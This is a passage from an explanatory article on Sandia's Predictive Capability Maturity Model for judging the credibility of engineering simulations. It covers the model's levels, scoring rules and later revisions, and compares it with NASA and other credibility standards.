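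The criteria in this row favor one side of the dispute about how to represent lack of knowledge. A Bayesian analysis that combines all uncertainty into one probability of overheating would score no higher than level 1, however thorough it was. A manager who sees that score might wrongly conclude that the team had skipped steps.

Sensitivity analysis, the other half of the row, identifies which inputs affect the result most. The Gemma team varied the slot's length, width and depth one at a time, and the width accounted for about 99% of the resulting variance. A manager who sees this knows to pay for better measurements of the width rather than the length or depth.

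### Code verification, level by level

Suppose a team writes a program that calculates the slab's temperature by dividing the slab into thin layers. At level 0, they trust the program because an experienced colleague wrote it and the temperatures look sensible.

For level 1, the team brings most of the software under formal management, including version control, and regularly runs unit tests, which check small pieces of the code separately, and regression tests, which rerun old problems to see whether the answers have changed. Regression tests can't expose a mistake that was there from the start. The team also compares the program with a few exact solutions and finds, say, that it is 3 °C off on one grid. It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether the cause is ordinary numerical error or a bug.

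Level 2 requires a more telling test, which checks whether the error shrinks as fast as theory predicts when the layers are made thinner. For many numerical methods, the error is roughly C × hᵖ, where C is a constant, h is the thickness of the layers and p is the order of accuracy, which theory supplies. If p is 2, halving the thickness should cut the error to a quarter, for example from 3 °C to 0.75 °C. If the error falls only to 1.5 °C, the observed order is 1 and something is wrong, even though an error of 1.5 °C might be small enough for the job.

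In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories counted 186 verification tests for Sierra/SM, its solid mechanics program. Most compared one numerical solution with one exact solution, and no active test checked the order of accuracy. By the 2007 descriptors, that evidence belongs at level 1 despite the number of tests.

The test requires an exact solution, but nobody can write one down for the equations in most engineering programs. Testers usually manufacture one instead. For the heat equation, a tester picks any smooth formula for the temperature and substitutes it into the equation. The two sides won't balance, so the tester adds the difference to the problem as an extra source of heat. The formula is then the exact solution of the altered problem, and the program should converge to it at the theoretical rate. The solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the test concerns only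 the mathematics.

Pilch reported such a test on a Sandia program for radiation transport. The expected order was 3.0, and the program achieved 2.93, 2.89 and 2.18 on three different meshes, or ways of dividing up the area. The first two results fall within the 10% tolerance that the Gemma report gives as typical, but the third does not. A failure like that may be caused by a bug or by the algorithm working less well on that kind of mesh, and the team has to find out which.

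*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* reports that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and uses blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it can and can't expose. The method misses mistakes whose effect shrinks as fast as the numerical scheme's normal error, because the observed order stays the same.

At level 3, the team has measured the order of all the important algorithms and tested all the important features against rigorous exact solutions. This is a big step, partly because features can fail in combination. A team could test every feature and still never test the two that its own problem uses together. Pilch illustrated the problem with ten features spread over two codes. Unit tests covered eight of them. Three larger verification tests covered all ten, with two tests using four features each and the third using two.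 But ten features can combine in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways, counting each feature alone as one. A test that uses four features covers at most 15 combinations and one that uses two covers 3, so the three tests covered at most 33, about 3% of the total. That percentage makes the testing look worse than it was, because no application needs all 1,023 combinations.

Gemma's evidence fits level 2 best. Its developers had automated order-of-accuracy tests for the equations that describe waves on metal surfaces, but not for the separate model of the slot, which lets in all the energy. When they refined the mesh for the cylinder, the observed order was 0.97 instead of the theoretical 2.0. They blamed the unverified slot model and a mesh that was too coarse around the slot.

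Teams sometimes compare their program with another one instead. Pilch called this a poor substitute and gave the reason as an inequality:

|Code 1 − truth| ≤ |Code 1 − Code 2| + |Code 2 − truth|

Close agreement between the codes makes the first term on the right small but has no effect on the second. If someone has already verified Code 2 properly, the team could run Code 1 on the same tests and skip the comparison.

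### Model validation, level by level

At level 0, a team has made few comparisons with experiment, if any, and relies on experience to judge whether its model is accurate.

Level 1 requires some numerical comparisons, though they may concern the wrong output or conditions, and the accuracy of the measurements may be unknown. This is stricter than Pilch's draft, in which a team could reach the second column with qualitative comparisons, such as noting that two curves on a slide look similar.

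The Gemma exercise produced level 1 evidence. The quantity of interest was the peak strength of the field inside the cylinder relative to the wave outside. The measured value was −9.0 decibels and the simulated value was 14.2, so the predicted field was more than 14 times as strong as the measured one. The team suspected that the experiment was at fault, because it had few readings near the narrow peak and had probably missed its top. They had no estimate of the measurement error and set it to zero, which they admitted was unrealistic. They had also tuned the slot's width to the same data, but said this was only to demonstrate the procedure.

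The 23-decibel gap is large, but because the experiment's error is unknown, the evidence would be at level 1 even if the two numbers had matched exactly.

To reach level 2, a team must measure the model's accuracy for some key outputs, using separate-effects tests and at least a few integral ones. The team must know the experimental uncertainties well for most of the separate-effects tests but may know them poorly for the integral ones. For the slab, this might mean conductivity measurements with stated margins of error, plus a few heated-slab tests in which the heating rate was somewhat uncertain.

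There are several ways to measure the mismatch. *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (Oberkampf, 2007), a talk given six months before the PCMM report, uses the area between the distribution curves of the predictions and the measurements. The area is in the same units as the output. If every measured temperature were 10 °C above its matching prediction, the mismatch would be 10 °C. In an example with a surface temperature at 1,000 seconds, the same output as in the slab problem, the mismatch was 24 °C. Oberkampf treated this as lack of knowledge about the model and widened the prediction by 24 °C on either side.

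Level 3 requires comparisons for all the important outputs, drawn from an extensive set of both kinds of test, with well-known experimental uncertainties throughout. Pilch sketched a possible set for a structure with joints. It starts with tests to find a joint's properties, then moves on to a single joint, a structure with several joints, a mock-up with a foam-packed object inside, and finally the full system. There are fewer tests as they become more complex. The aim is to have a model that is right for the right reason, which a match on the full system alone would not establish.

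The detailed text adds a condition that an assessor using only the table would miss. Most predictions for integral tests, and some for separate-effects tests, should be blind, meaning that the analysts make them before seeing the measurements. This may be the best protection against tuning a model until it matches the measurements.

Integral tests at level 3 should also be "very similar" to the intended use. Oberkampf and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether the slab experiments, which did not reach the regulation's heating rate, are similar enough, so two careful assessors could disagree.

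### How the scoring works

Each level adds its descriptors to those of the levels below, which makes sense for tasks such as running regression tests. This rule can't apply literally to entries that describe shortcomings. For example, one level 1 descriptor for validation is "large or unknown" experimental uncertainties, but measuring those uncertainties shouldn't prevent a team from reaching a higher level. Assessors have to read such entries as the worst allowed at that level.

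Oberkampf and colleagues commonly found that a team had met only some of a level's descriptors. They therefore allow scores in tenths, so a team that has met level 1 and half of level 2 gets 1.5. They don't say how much each descriptor counts. If a team has done everything for level 2 in code verification except the peer review, an assessor who counts descriptors might give it 1.7, while one who considers the review a formality might give it 1.9.

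Each score is based only on what has been achieved at the time of the assessment. Planned experiments and nearly finished results don't count, and a result gets no credit for looking good in a programme review. The people who score an element should know it in detail, and on a smaller project the manager may know enough to score all six. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend keeping the six scores separate, but if a summary is required, they suggest giving the minimum, average and maximum together.

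The Predictive Capability Maturity Model deliberately does not score documentation, on the grounds that records, traceability and reproducibility prove that evidence exists but don't make it any better. A mesh study is equally informative whether or not it was properly filed. The paper accepts that documentation matters and points out that regulators require it for reactor safety and nuclear waste storage. The distinction is logical, but a manager can't tell from a score of 2 whether there is a file to back it up. The reviews at levels 2 and 3 help somewhat, since reviewers need some record to examine.

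The table also has no row for scenarios, the situations that a system might have to survive. In the April talk, Oberkampf had listed identifying scenarios as the first element of predictive capability. In the October report, the environment is part of the system description, which people settle before scoring starts, and uncertainty about the environment comes under uncertainty quantification. The project could score 3 in every row for a fire that heats the slab from one side, even if nobody has thought of a fire that heats it from both sides.

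### Why verification limits the other scores

Two elements have a ceiling. Neither validation nor uncertainty quantification can score more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores:

highest allowed score = min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

An assessor therefore has to score the two verification elements first. If code verification scores 1 and solution verification scores 0, validation can score at most 2, even if the experiments alone would merit a 3.

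Validation is supposed to test the equations, but a team actually compares the program's output with the experiment. The comparison tests the equations only if the program solves them correctly, the numerical error is small and nobody has made a mistake with the inputs. Oberkampf and colleagues say that these assumptions are commonly unfounded. In the Gemma case, the team estimated that numerical error could account for 1 decibel in one direction and 3 in the other, so a coarse mesh was unlikely to explain a gap of 23 decibels. That estimate gave them grounds to look for another cause. A bug in the slot model remained possible, because nobody had verified that model.

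The ceiling on the validation score is much looser than the argument for it supports. The scale stops at 3, so the rule has no effect unless one of the verification scores is below 1, and even a verification score of 0 only lowers a validation score of 3 to 2. A team that has never examined its numerical error can still claim level 2 for validation, with measured accuracy for key outputs, even though by Oberkampf and colleagues' own reasoning it doesn't know what it has measured. A limit of one level above the lower verification score would have fitted the argument better.

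The same reasoning explains an apparent inconsistency between the rows. In solution verification, levels 2 and 3 require the numerical errors to be small. In validation, no level requires the model to be close to the experiment, only that the team measure the difference carefully. Oberkampf and colleagues defended this on the grounds that a team has to reduce large numerical errors first because they spoil the comparison with experiment. Once those errors are small, any large difference that remains is a finding about the physics.

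This is a good reason, but it means the solution verification row grades more than effort. A team that rigorously estimates its numerical error and finds it large still matches a level 0 descriptor. "Small" is also undefined. An error of 5 °C is small if a slab's computed temperature is 90 °C below its limit but large if it is only 4 °C below, so an assessor can hardly apply the word without considering the decision.

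### Setting targets

Each column has a note on the kind of decision it commonly suits, which depends on how serious the decision's consequences are and how far the decision relies on simulation.

| Level | Consequences | Reliance on simulation | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Minimal | Scoping studies |
| 1 | Moderate | Some | Preliminary design |
| 2 | High | High | Supporting the qualification of a product |
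| 3 | High | The decision rests mainly on it | Qualifying or certifying a product |

The consequences are the same at levels 2 and 3, but the manager's other evidence differs. If engineers have also tested the complete system, the simulation is one source of evidence among several, and level 2 may be enough. If nobody can test the complete system, little other evidence could reveal an error in the simulation.

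These notes are advice, and an assessor is supposed to ignore them while scoring. After the scoring, the project team goes through the table again, reading the descriptors as requirements and choosing a target for each element. Oberkampf and colleagues separate the two passes mainly for objectivity. An assessor who knows that the project needs a score of 2 has a reason to give that score.

They also had practical objections to including risk in the scale, which Pilch's draft had done. Estimating the likelihood and consequences of failure for a complex system requires a large, expensive separate analysis. Decision makers' tolerance for risk varies and is hard to measure. A scale based on tolerance also brings the requirement back into the assessment, because people judge whether a risk is tolerable by comparing it with what they would accept.

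### A worked assessment

Oberkampf and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented project. They mark an element green if it meets its target, yellow if it falls short by up to one level, pink if it falls short by up to two, and red if it falls short by up to three.

| Element | Assessed | Required | Shortfall | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
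| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

This team's model has good physics, but the team has never checked its numerical error and has run it only with fixed inputs. The ceiling for validation and uncertainty quantification is 0 + 2 = 2. Both elements score below 2, so the ceiling hasn't lowered either score.

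Sandia National Laboratories (2010) describes comparing achieved with desired levels as a way to set priorities and allocate resources. The team has reason to improve solution verification before uncertainty quantification, even though uncertainty quantification has the only red cell. Its target is 3, but the ceiling keeps it at 2 until solution verification reaches at least level 1. Uncertainty quantification may also take hundreds of runs, which the team will have to repeat if the mesh turns out to be too coarse.

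A sensible manager would therefore fund solution verification first. It needs analysts and computing time but no new experiments, and reaching level 1 is enough to raise the ceiling to 3. Adding missing parts to the geometry changes the mesh, so the team should decide which parts to add before it spends much on estimating the error. The manager should also arrange the experiments needed for validation early. Oberkampf and colleagues found that poor coordination between simulation and experiments was among the most common and damaging problems in Advanced Simulation and Computing, a programme of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

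The manager might also question the targets, since code verification is green in this example only because its target is low. Level 1 for code verification suits preliminary design, but level 3 for uncertainty quantification suits a decision that rests mainly on simulation. A project could meet both targets without measuring its program's order of accuracy, and a bug could then distort every run behind its uncertainty estimate.

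Oberkampf and colleagues don't explain how they chose the targets for this invented project. On real projects, they found that setting targets was difficult but useful, because it got the simulation team talking to the people who would use the results. They thought this conversation was especially important when those people were not the ones paying for the work.

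## How Sandia's teams assign scores, from 2008 on

Oberkampf and colleagues defined the levels but left each project to decide how to agree on a score. On some projects, one analyst quickly filled in the whole table alone, while on others, analysts, programmers and experimenters met repeatedly until they agreed. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that teams also read the descriptors differently and had different ideas of what an assessment was for. A manager therefore could not assume that a 2 from one project meant the same as a 2 from another.

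### Three rewrites in six years

Sandia rewrote the model three times after 2007:

| Generation | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2007 | Six elements, with one score each |
| Second | From 2008 | Several sub-elements under each element, 25 in all |
| Third | 2011 | Scores based on the quality of the evidence for each sub-element |
| Fourth | 2013 | Rewritten descriptors, new elements and a set procedure |

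Pilch started the second generation to clarify what each element covers. In the 2007 table, a single code verification score covered software management, testing and peer review. A score of 1.5 could mean good tests without peer review or weaker tests with it. Sub-elements let an assessor record each of the three separately.

For the third generation, Pilch and colleagues asked for evidence on each sub-element and a judgement of its quality. Because nobody can judge evidence that a team can't produce, this partly reversed the 2007 decision to give no credit for documentation. Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, built a spreadsheet for recording the results, and several teams used and liked it.

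Hills and colleagues were supposed to develop a consistent way of running assessments with the existing table, but they soon found its wording too unclear and rewrote it, which produced the fourth generation. They concluded that Sandia had kept revising the table through three generations without settling how to manage an assessment, partly because nobody had formally agreed on its purpose.

### What people disliked

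Everyone on the review team had experience with the PCMM or something similar, and the team sought out some of the PCMM's most vocal sceptics. Even specialists in verification and validation found some descriptors vague. Simulations that combine several kinds of physics were awkward to score, because a team might model heat flow well and fracture badly but have to give one number for both. Many people also seemed to believe that any simulation for the nuclear weapons programme had to reach level 2. Hills and colleagues say this is wrong, and that simulations with lower scores often give decision makers very useful information.

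A more serious complaint was that assessments changed little. They changed a project's plans or improved communication with its customer (the people who would use the results) in only a few areas. Their main effect was to get team members talking to one another. Oberkampf and colleagues had counted such conversations as a major benefit, but an analyst who fills in the table alone doesn't have them.

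People who had done assessments in teams were generally more positive. But some people thought the exercise was a waste of time because their customers already trusted them. Clearer descriptors won't persuade them, since the PCMM assumes that trust in a person is not enough.

### Training and four pilots

Hills and colleagues wanted every assessment team to include at least one customer, analyst, code developer, experimenter and PCMM specialist. They trained a group of specialists in six sessions totaling nine hours, with roughly one element per session. They changed the spreadsheet during the sessions in response to questions, which probably improved the wording but meant the specialists were learning a scale that was still changing.

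Four teams then tried the revised version on weapons-related simulations:

| Pilot | Subject | Meetings | Earlier PCMM experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61 captive carry | Aerodynamics of a B61 nuclear bomb carried by an aircraft | One introductory, one for assessment, plus individual conversations | Medium |
| Thermal-mechanical safety | Safety of a full system in events driven by heat | One introductory, one for assessment | Medium |
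| QASPR, a programme to qualify parts without the Sandia Pulsed Reactor | Behaviour of one type of transistor in a threat environment | One introductory, one for assessment, one follow-up | High |
| Neutron tube | Part of a neutron generator | One introductory, two for assessment | Medium |

Not every team was made up as planned. Each listed a "stakeholder", but only the neutron tube team also named a customer. The thermal team needed about a month's notice to schedule a meeting and still didn't always get a balanced group. The QASPR team assigned people only the elements they knew about, so the experimenters' representative handled validation and uncertainty quantification, while the lead developers of the two codes handled all the elements.

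The pilots were not independent tests either. The leader of the QASPR pilot also moderated its assessment, and one of the report's authors was the neutron tube team's specialist. These overlaps are understandable when few people know a method well, but they make favourable comments less persuasive.

### What the teams reported

Two of the four teams named specific benefits. The B61 team found a gap in its validation hierarchy, the planned series of tests that runs from materials up to the full system. It also realised that its documentation was poor, and described the assessment as a high-quality project review. The QASPR team's analysts learned that they would need more formal checks of input and output files before anyone used their simulation for qualification. The neutron tube team said only that it saw value in the process.

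The B61 and neutron tube teams both called the method too complicated and too subjective. The neutron tube team added that it was too costly to use everywhere. The B61 team found it hard to compare projects, and could not tell whether a score of 0 meant no work or no worthwhile work. It found this "very discouraging". It also thought that formal credibility assessments were premature at a laboratory with no formal process for PIRTs, the design of experiments or validation.

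Opinions within the thermal team were polarised. Some members didn't see why they needed a PCMM assessment when a PIRT had already identified the gaps. The team had little confidence in scores that covered several kinds of physics at once. It suspected that better scores would require a more formal process, although most people wanted a simpler one. It proposed instead dividing the problem into groups of two or three physical effects or components and assessing each group separately.

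Customers were the hardest people to involve. Some would not name a target level and deferred to the simulation experts, and the B61 team thought its stakeholders had too little interest or knowledge to set targets. This undermines the comparison between required and achieved levels. If the manager who must approve the heated slab leaves the target to the slab's analysts, the analysts set the standard for their own work.

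Hills and colleagues assessed their own project and concluded that it met its requirements. But they also printed the teams' raw feedback, much of it unflattering.

### From private scores to a team meeting

After the pilots, they revised the procedure. A team should now meet several preconditions before it starts:

- It has a leader and the right experts.
- It understands what the customer needs.
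- It has a PIRT for the intended use.
- It can mesh and run problems like the intended one.
- It has compared some results with physical data.

The last two exist because an assessment is expensive, and a team can find out that a simulation doesn't run without doing one. The new descriptors refer to the PIRT, so Hills and colleagues say a team can't do the assessment without one. Yet some pilot teams had no PIRT, and some people didn't know what one was.

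The assessment then has six steps:

1. The team checks the preconditions.
2. It meets to go through the process and the spreadsheet.
3. It decides which elements matter to the customer.
4. Each member privately scores the elements he or she knows about.
5. The team meets to compare scores and tries to agree. If it can't, it records the range.
6. It meets again to discuss what the results mean for the project and what it has learned.

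Scoring privately first is sensible because the most senior person might otherwise settle the score by speaking first. It can also reveal information that some of the team lack. An analyst might give the slab's validation a 2 because the experiments came with stated margins of error, while an experimenter who knows that those margins didn't account for a faulty sensor might give it a 1. Their disagreement is more useful to the team than either score because it leads them to discuss the sensor.

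The pilot teams found it hard to agree and had to make many compromises. The thermal team said it reached consensus in an ad hoc way, and attributed this to the team's dynamics, the large number of sub-elements, or both.

### What the fourth generation scores

The final 2013 version has nine elements and 39 sub-elements. One new element covers how well the team understands the customer's needs. Two others cover experimental data, one for data used to tune material models and one for data used in validation. Validation became two elements, one for the hierarchy of tests and one for individual models, and these absorbed the old row for physics and material models. The table is longer even though people had complained about complexity, but the team now selects the parts relevant to its customer.

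Solution verification shows how the sub-elements work:

| Sub-element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Effect of the mesh not examined | Effect studied for at least one output, perhaps only qualitatively | Error estimated for at least one output and shown as error bars | The same for all the outputs of interest |
| Uncertainty in the error estimate | Not examined | Examined, perhaps only qualitatively | Estimated for at least one output | Estimated for all the outputs of interest |
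| Simulation input files | No inspection reported | Analysts inspect their own | Somebody else inspects them | An independent team inspects them formally |
| Input files for processing the results | No inspection reported | Analysts inspect their own | Somebody else inspects them | An independent team inspects them formally |
| Technical review | None reported | The assessment team reviews the work | External reviewers do | External reviewers also certify it |

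Some of the changes fix problems in the 2007 table. Numerical errors no longer have to be small at levels 2 and 3, so a team that carefully estimates a large error gets credit for the work. Teams also get credit, under a new geometry sub-element, for measuring how much the simplified features affect the answer. Level 2 reviewers must now be external (last row of the table above), which the 2007 report had left unclear. The new version still doesn't define what certification at level 3 involves.

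In the code verification row, teams are asked to report which features their tests cover, singly and in pairs. Ten features have 1,023 possible combinations but only 45 pairs, so testing pairs is far more manageable, and it still catches many failures that occur only when features are used together. But the order of accuracy no longer appears in the published descriptors, so a team could apparently reach level 3 without checking that its program's errors shrink at the theoretical rate. That check was the main technical requirement at level 2 in 2007. Hills and colleagues don't mention the old ceiling on validation scores either, so poor verification may no longer limit the validation score.

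The table's developers considered adding an element for the quality of the analyst, covering training, experience with similar problems and whether the work suits the customer's needs. Sandia's earlier study of readiness levels had found that expertise has a profound effect on predictions, which supported including it. They called the idea "too hot to handle" for the time being and left it out, but expected it to become more relevant when Sandia hires outside analysts. The table also doesn't cover whether the chosen numerical method suits the problem. They say this choice can matter nearly as much as the physical model, for example in shock physics and turbulence.

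### Why "maturity" left the column headings

Hills and colleagues renamed the columns from "Maturity Level 0" to "Maturity Level 3" as "Level 0" to "Level 3", and deleted the notes that linked each level to a kind of decision, such as level 2 to supporting a product's qualification. Users had objected that "maturity" implied a grade, and a maturity score was hard to explain to analysts and customers. Hills and colleagues wanted the new headings to suggest categories. They say that grading was never really the goal, and blame unclear writing and neglect of the assessment process for the impression that it was.

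Kelly, Rider and colleagues, also at Sandia, described the model differently in a report from the same year, *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*. They wrote that under the PCMM each technical area is "examined, graded and evidence is collected", and urged people who simulate computer hardware to test their simulators more thoroughly. William Rider was an author of both reports.

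The levels still run from worse to better, and teams still compare the level they achieved with a target, so an analyst who gets a 0 will probably feel graded regardless of the heading. Deleting the notes may have had more practical effect. It removed the likely source of the belief that weapons work must reach level 2, but it also gave customers, who were already reluctant to name targets, less guidance on choosing them.

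### Room for judgement in the wording

The new descriptors are longer and more specific, but assessors still have to interpret them. To reach level 3 for geometry, a model must include "all" the major features and "most" of the minor ones, and the assessment team decides what those words mean. In the row on defining a validation hierarchy, an incomplete hierarchy meets level 1 and an incomplete hierarchy with more than one tier meets level 2, so a team that has defined two of its four tiers meets both.

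The Level 0 descriptor for calculating the effect of uncertainties seems to contain a misprint. It reads that the team has reported the effect, but presumably should read that the team hasn't.

Other differences would remain even after careful proofreading. The table gives level 1 if the intended use lies wholly outside the tested conditions, level 2 if it lies partly outside and level 3 if it lies within them. Assessors could therefore still disagree about the slab, as they could in 2007. One might treat the prediction as wholly outside the tested conditions because of the heating rate and give it a 1, while another might give it a 2 because the experiments matched other conditions, such as the starting temperature.

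### How to tell whether assessors agree

Hills and colleagues wanted assessments to be consistent, meaning roughly that the same process should lead to the same results. Their pilots could not show whether the new version achieved this, because each of the four teams scored a different simulation. A difference between two teams' scores might have come from the assessors or from the simulations. A proper test would have two teams score the same simulation independently.

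The thermal team came closest to testing whether scorers agree, by having several people score some of the same sub-elements. It reported "relatively large scatter" in their scores but did not calculate a measure of agreement.

One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors each score 20 sub-elements, giving level 1 to half of them and level 2 to the other half, and their scores match on 12. Their observed agreement is 60%, but they would have agreed half the time if they had assigned those levels at random. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

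Basic kappa treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 2 the same as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa penalises wider gaps more, but someone has to choose the weights, because an ordinal scale doesn't specify how much worse each gap is. Any report of a weighted kappa for PCMM scores should therefore state the weights.

Such a calculation could use the private scores from step 4, if enough people score each sub-element, but not the scores from after the meeting, because the team has already negotiated them. High agreement would not prove that the scores were right, since assessors who attended the same nine hours of training could easily share the same mistakes. Hills and colleagues treat validity as a separate goal.

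### A planning meeting more than a score

Hills and colleagues strongly recommended freezing the fourth generation for several years because frequent changes confused people. The B61 team had said that constant changes had badly hurt adoption. But the fourth generation's nine elements do not appear in Sandia's later training material. *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019) shows a spreadsheet with six elements and 27 sub-elements, close to the version the pilot teams had used. It has no separate elements for the customer and the experimental data.

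For each sub-element, the spreadsheet has columns for the target level, the level achieved, links to the evidence, comments, and whether the achieved level is adequate for the intended use. Scores don't have to be whole numbers. But Beghini and Mullins play down the scores by putting "scoring" in quotation marks and telling teams that the levels are not a final report card.

Beghini and Mullins propose an alternative in which a team lists the activities its model needs and reports what percentage it has completed. If a project only wants to use an existing model as it is, the list might contain little more than a review by one colleague and a mesh study. Assessors should find it easier to agree on whether someone has done a mesh study than on whether a model deserves a 1 or a 2. But a team can reach 100% by writing an undemanding list, and Beghini and Mullins warn that a model at 100% is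 not necessarily fully credible.

Their working definition of credibility combines the result's pedigree, meaning the maturity of the tools and the rigour of the checks, with the customer's acceptance of the result for its intended use. By this definition, an analyst with a trusting customer is already partway to credibility, which gives some support to the people who had called assessments a waste of time. Pedigree and acceptance are better kept separate, because a customer can accept a poor result.

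Sandia staff also taught the method to engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) present it as a guided discussion, with perhaps an hour for each element. A facilitator, often a specialist in verification and validation, leads the meeting. One person is responsible for each element and follows up on its gaps. The course replaces "maturity levels" with "level of rigor", although Beghini and Mullins were still using the older term that year. Eckert and colleagues are also less strict about the PIRT than Hills and colleagues were, and suggest that a team without one consider doing it first.

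Eckert and colleagues turn the sub-elements into questions. For geometry, they ask which features the analysts left out and whether anyone has run the simulation with different amounts of detail. For code verification, they show a report from a tool that compares a problem's input file with Sandia's test suite, so a team can look up the test coverage instead of arguing about it. In their example, a simple heat-conduction problem, verification tests covered 91% of the individual features and 73% of the pairs of features.

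Some questions still overlap. The course has questions about "model accuracy" under physics and "physical accuracy" under validation, and both sets cover whether the comparisons with experiment are quantitative and include uncertainty. The physics row is supposed to cover separate-effects tests, and a team that misses the distinction will count the same experiments twice.

### Software for the evidence

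The pilot teams had asked for a proper place to store evidence so that later projects could reuse it. *Credibility Framework* (Orient, Clay and Verstraete, 2020) describes Sandia software that provides one. The software holds the PIRT and the PCMM table, and users attach files to each sub-element so that a reviewer can open, for example, the mesh study behind a score. It also records each assessor's role, such as analyst, customer or experimenter. By 2020, some high-consequence programmes had begun to use it.

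Teams can choose their own elements and levels. One example uses low, medium and high instead of 0 to 3. This flexibility means teams doing a quick design study can avoid the paperwork that a qualification needs, but it makes scores from different projects even harder to compare.

The software can also average the scores of several respondents. If a developer gives code verification a 3 and an analyst gives it a 1, the average is 2, a level neither of them chose. The 2013 procedure would have reported the range, 1 to 3, which shows the manager that they disagree. With the software, a manager has to check the individual scores to see who gave which, which is possible because it records respondents' roles.

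Thirteen years after the first PCMM table, its users still hadn't settled whether a score was quantitative or qualitative. Orient and colleagues describe the PCMM as "quantitative but 'circumstantial'" evidence on one slide and as a qualitative metric on another.

### Automating the calculations

Aaron Krueger, Casey Jelsema and Robert Pfeiffer worked on reducing a different part of the effort in the Gemma demonstration, which Sandia National Laboratories published in 2023. They built automated workflows for solution verification, for calibration and validation, and for estimating the effect of uncertain inputs. An analyst can change the mesh or an input and repeat the whole calculation without setting up each run by hand.

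The workflows produce the numbers for a standard method from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The method first finds the difference between simulation and experiment, E. It then combines the known uncertainties:

u = √(u²numerical + u²input + u²experimental)

Suppose these three uncertainties for the slab were 3, 4 and 12 °C, which combine to √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 °C. If the simulation missed the measured temperature by 40 °C, the known uncertainties could not easily explain the gap, and the team would suspect the model. If it missed by 10 °C, the team could not distinguish the model's own error from the uncertainties, and would learn more by reducing the largest one, the experimental uncertainty.

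Two analysts who give the workflows the same inputs should get the same u. No one has shown that analysts agree this way on PCMM levels. But the formula covers only part of the table. Krueger and colleagues assumed that the uncertainty from the physics was low, based on expert judgement recorded in a PIRT. They treated coding errors as negligible because the program had verification tests, although the slot model was unverified. They also set the experimental uncertainty to zero, which made u too small. The workflow calculates a value whether or not that uncertainty is included, so an assessor has to read the assumptions to notice the problem.

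## Other credibility scales for simulation since 2008

Under the PCMM, a project team usually sets its own targets and scores itself, and a shortfall appears only as a coloured cell in a table. Later schemes for spacecraft, medical devices and cars also collect evidence element by element. They differ in what they grade, what sets the required level, who grades, and what happens when a simulation misses a requirement.

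### What the schemes grade

NASA replaced its 2006 trial scales with a full standard in July 2008. It did this work in response to a 2004 report on what the Columbia shuttle accident meant for the whole agency. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), is known as 7009B. It splits the earlier single assessment into two because the people who build a simulation are often not the people who use it.

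| Assessment | Factors |
|---|---|
| The simulation, when its developers release it | Origin of the data used to build it; verification; validation; technical review; management of the development process |
| A particular set of results | Match between this use and the permitted ones; origin of the inputs; uncertainty; sensitivity to the inputs; technical review; management of the process of use |

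Each factor gets a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A team that meets most of a level's conditions gets no partial credit. The two management factors resemble the old software maturity models, whose approach the PCMM had dropped.

The biggest difference from the PCMM is in validation:

| Level | What validation requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model's concept suits the problem |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements on a representative system, for some important outputs |
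| 3 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and much of its operating range |
| 4 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs and the whole range |

From level 2 upwards, the simulation has to match the measurements, so a well-tested slab model that is 100 °C off would stay at level 1, however high its PCMM score. A manager can therefore learn more about accuracy from NASA's score than from a PCMM score, but a low NASA score is as ambiguous as a low reading on Logan and Nitta's validation meter.

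Each project defines in advance what counts as agreement. At minimum, the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and measured averages must overlap, but poor measurements make this easier to achieve. Suppose the slab model predicts 800 ± 20 °C and the experiment gives 900 °C. If the thermometer is accurate to ±10 °C, the ranges don't overlap and the model fails. If it is accurate only to ±90 °C, the ranges overlap and the model meets the minimum. NASA tells teams to assess the measurements as rigorously as the model, which should catch the worst cases, but a sensible project would also set a stricter criterion.

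Levels 2 to 4 also accept agreement with a more detailed simulation that has reached the same level. The first time anyone uses a simulation, its score for matching earlier uses can't exceed 1, however well the team has tested it.

Barna Szabó, who writes for a company that develops engineering software, objects in *Trustworthiness in simulation* that the NASA and ASME standards require only evidence that a team carried out the right activities. Szabó argues that this doesn't show a decision maker whether the predictions are reliable enough. The objection is only partly fair to NASA's standard, because its validation factor does cover results.

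Other schemes also grade the organisation behind the model. DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), a recommended practice from a Norwegian certification company, has one procedure for the model and another for establishing its supplier's maturity. Assessing the supplier makes sense for a buyer who will order many models from the same firm, though a mature supplier can still deliver a bad model.

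Carmakers buy many models from suppliers too. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes two schemes for that industry. The association prostep ivip draws a "credibility spider chart", in which each criterion has its own spoke and a weak one shows up as a dent. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, has a questionnaire on five areas: robustness and sensitivity, uncertainty and margins, verification, validation, and use. A short memo summarises how rigorously the team treated each area.

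### What sets the required level

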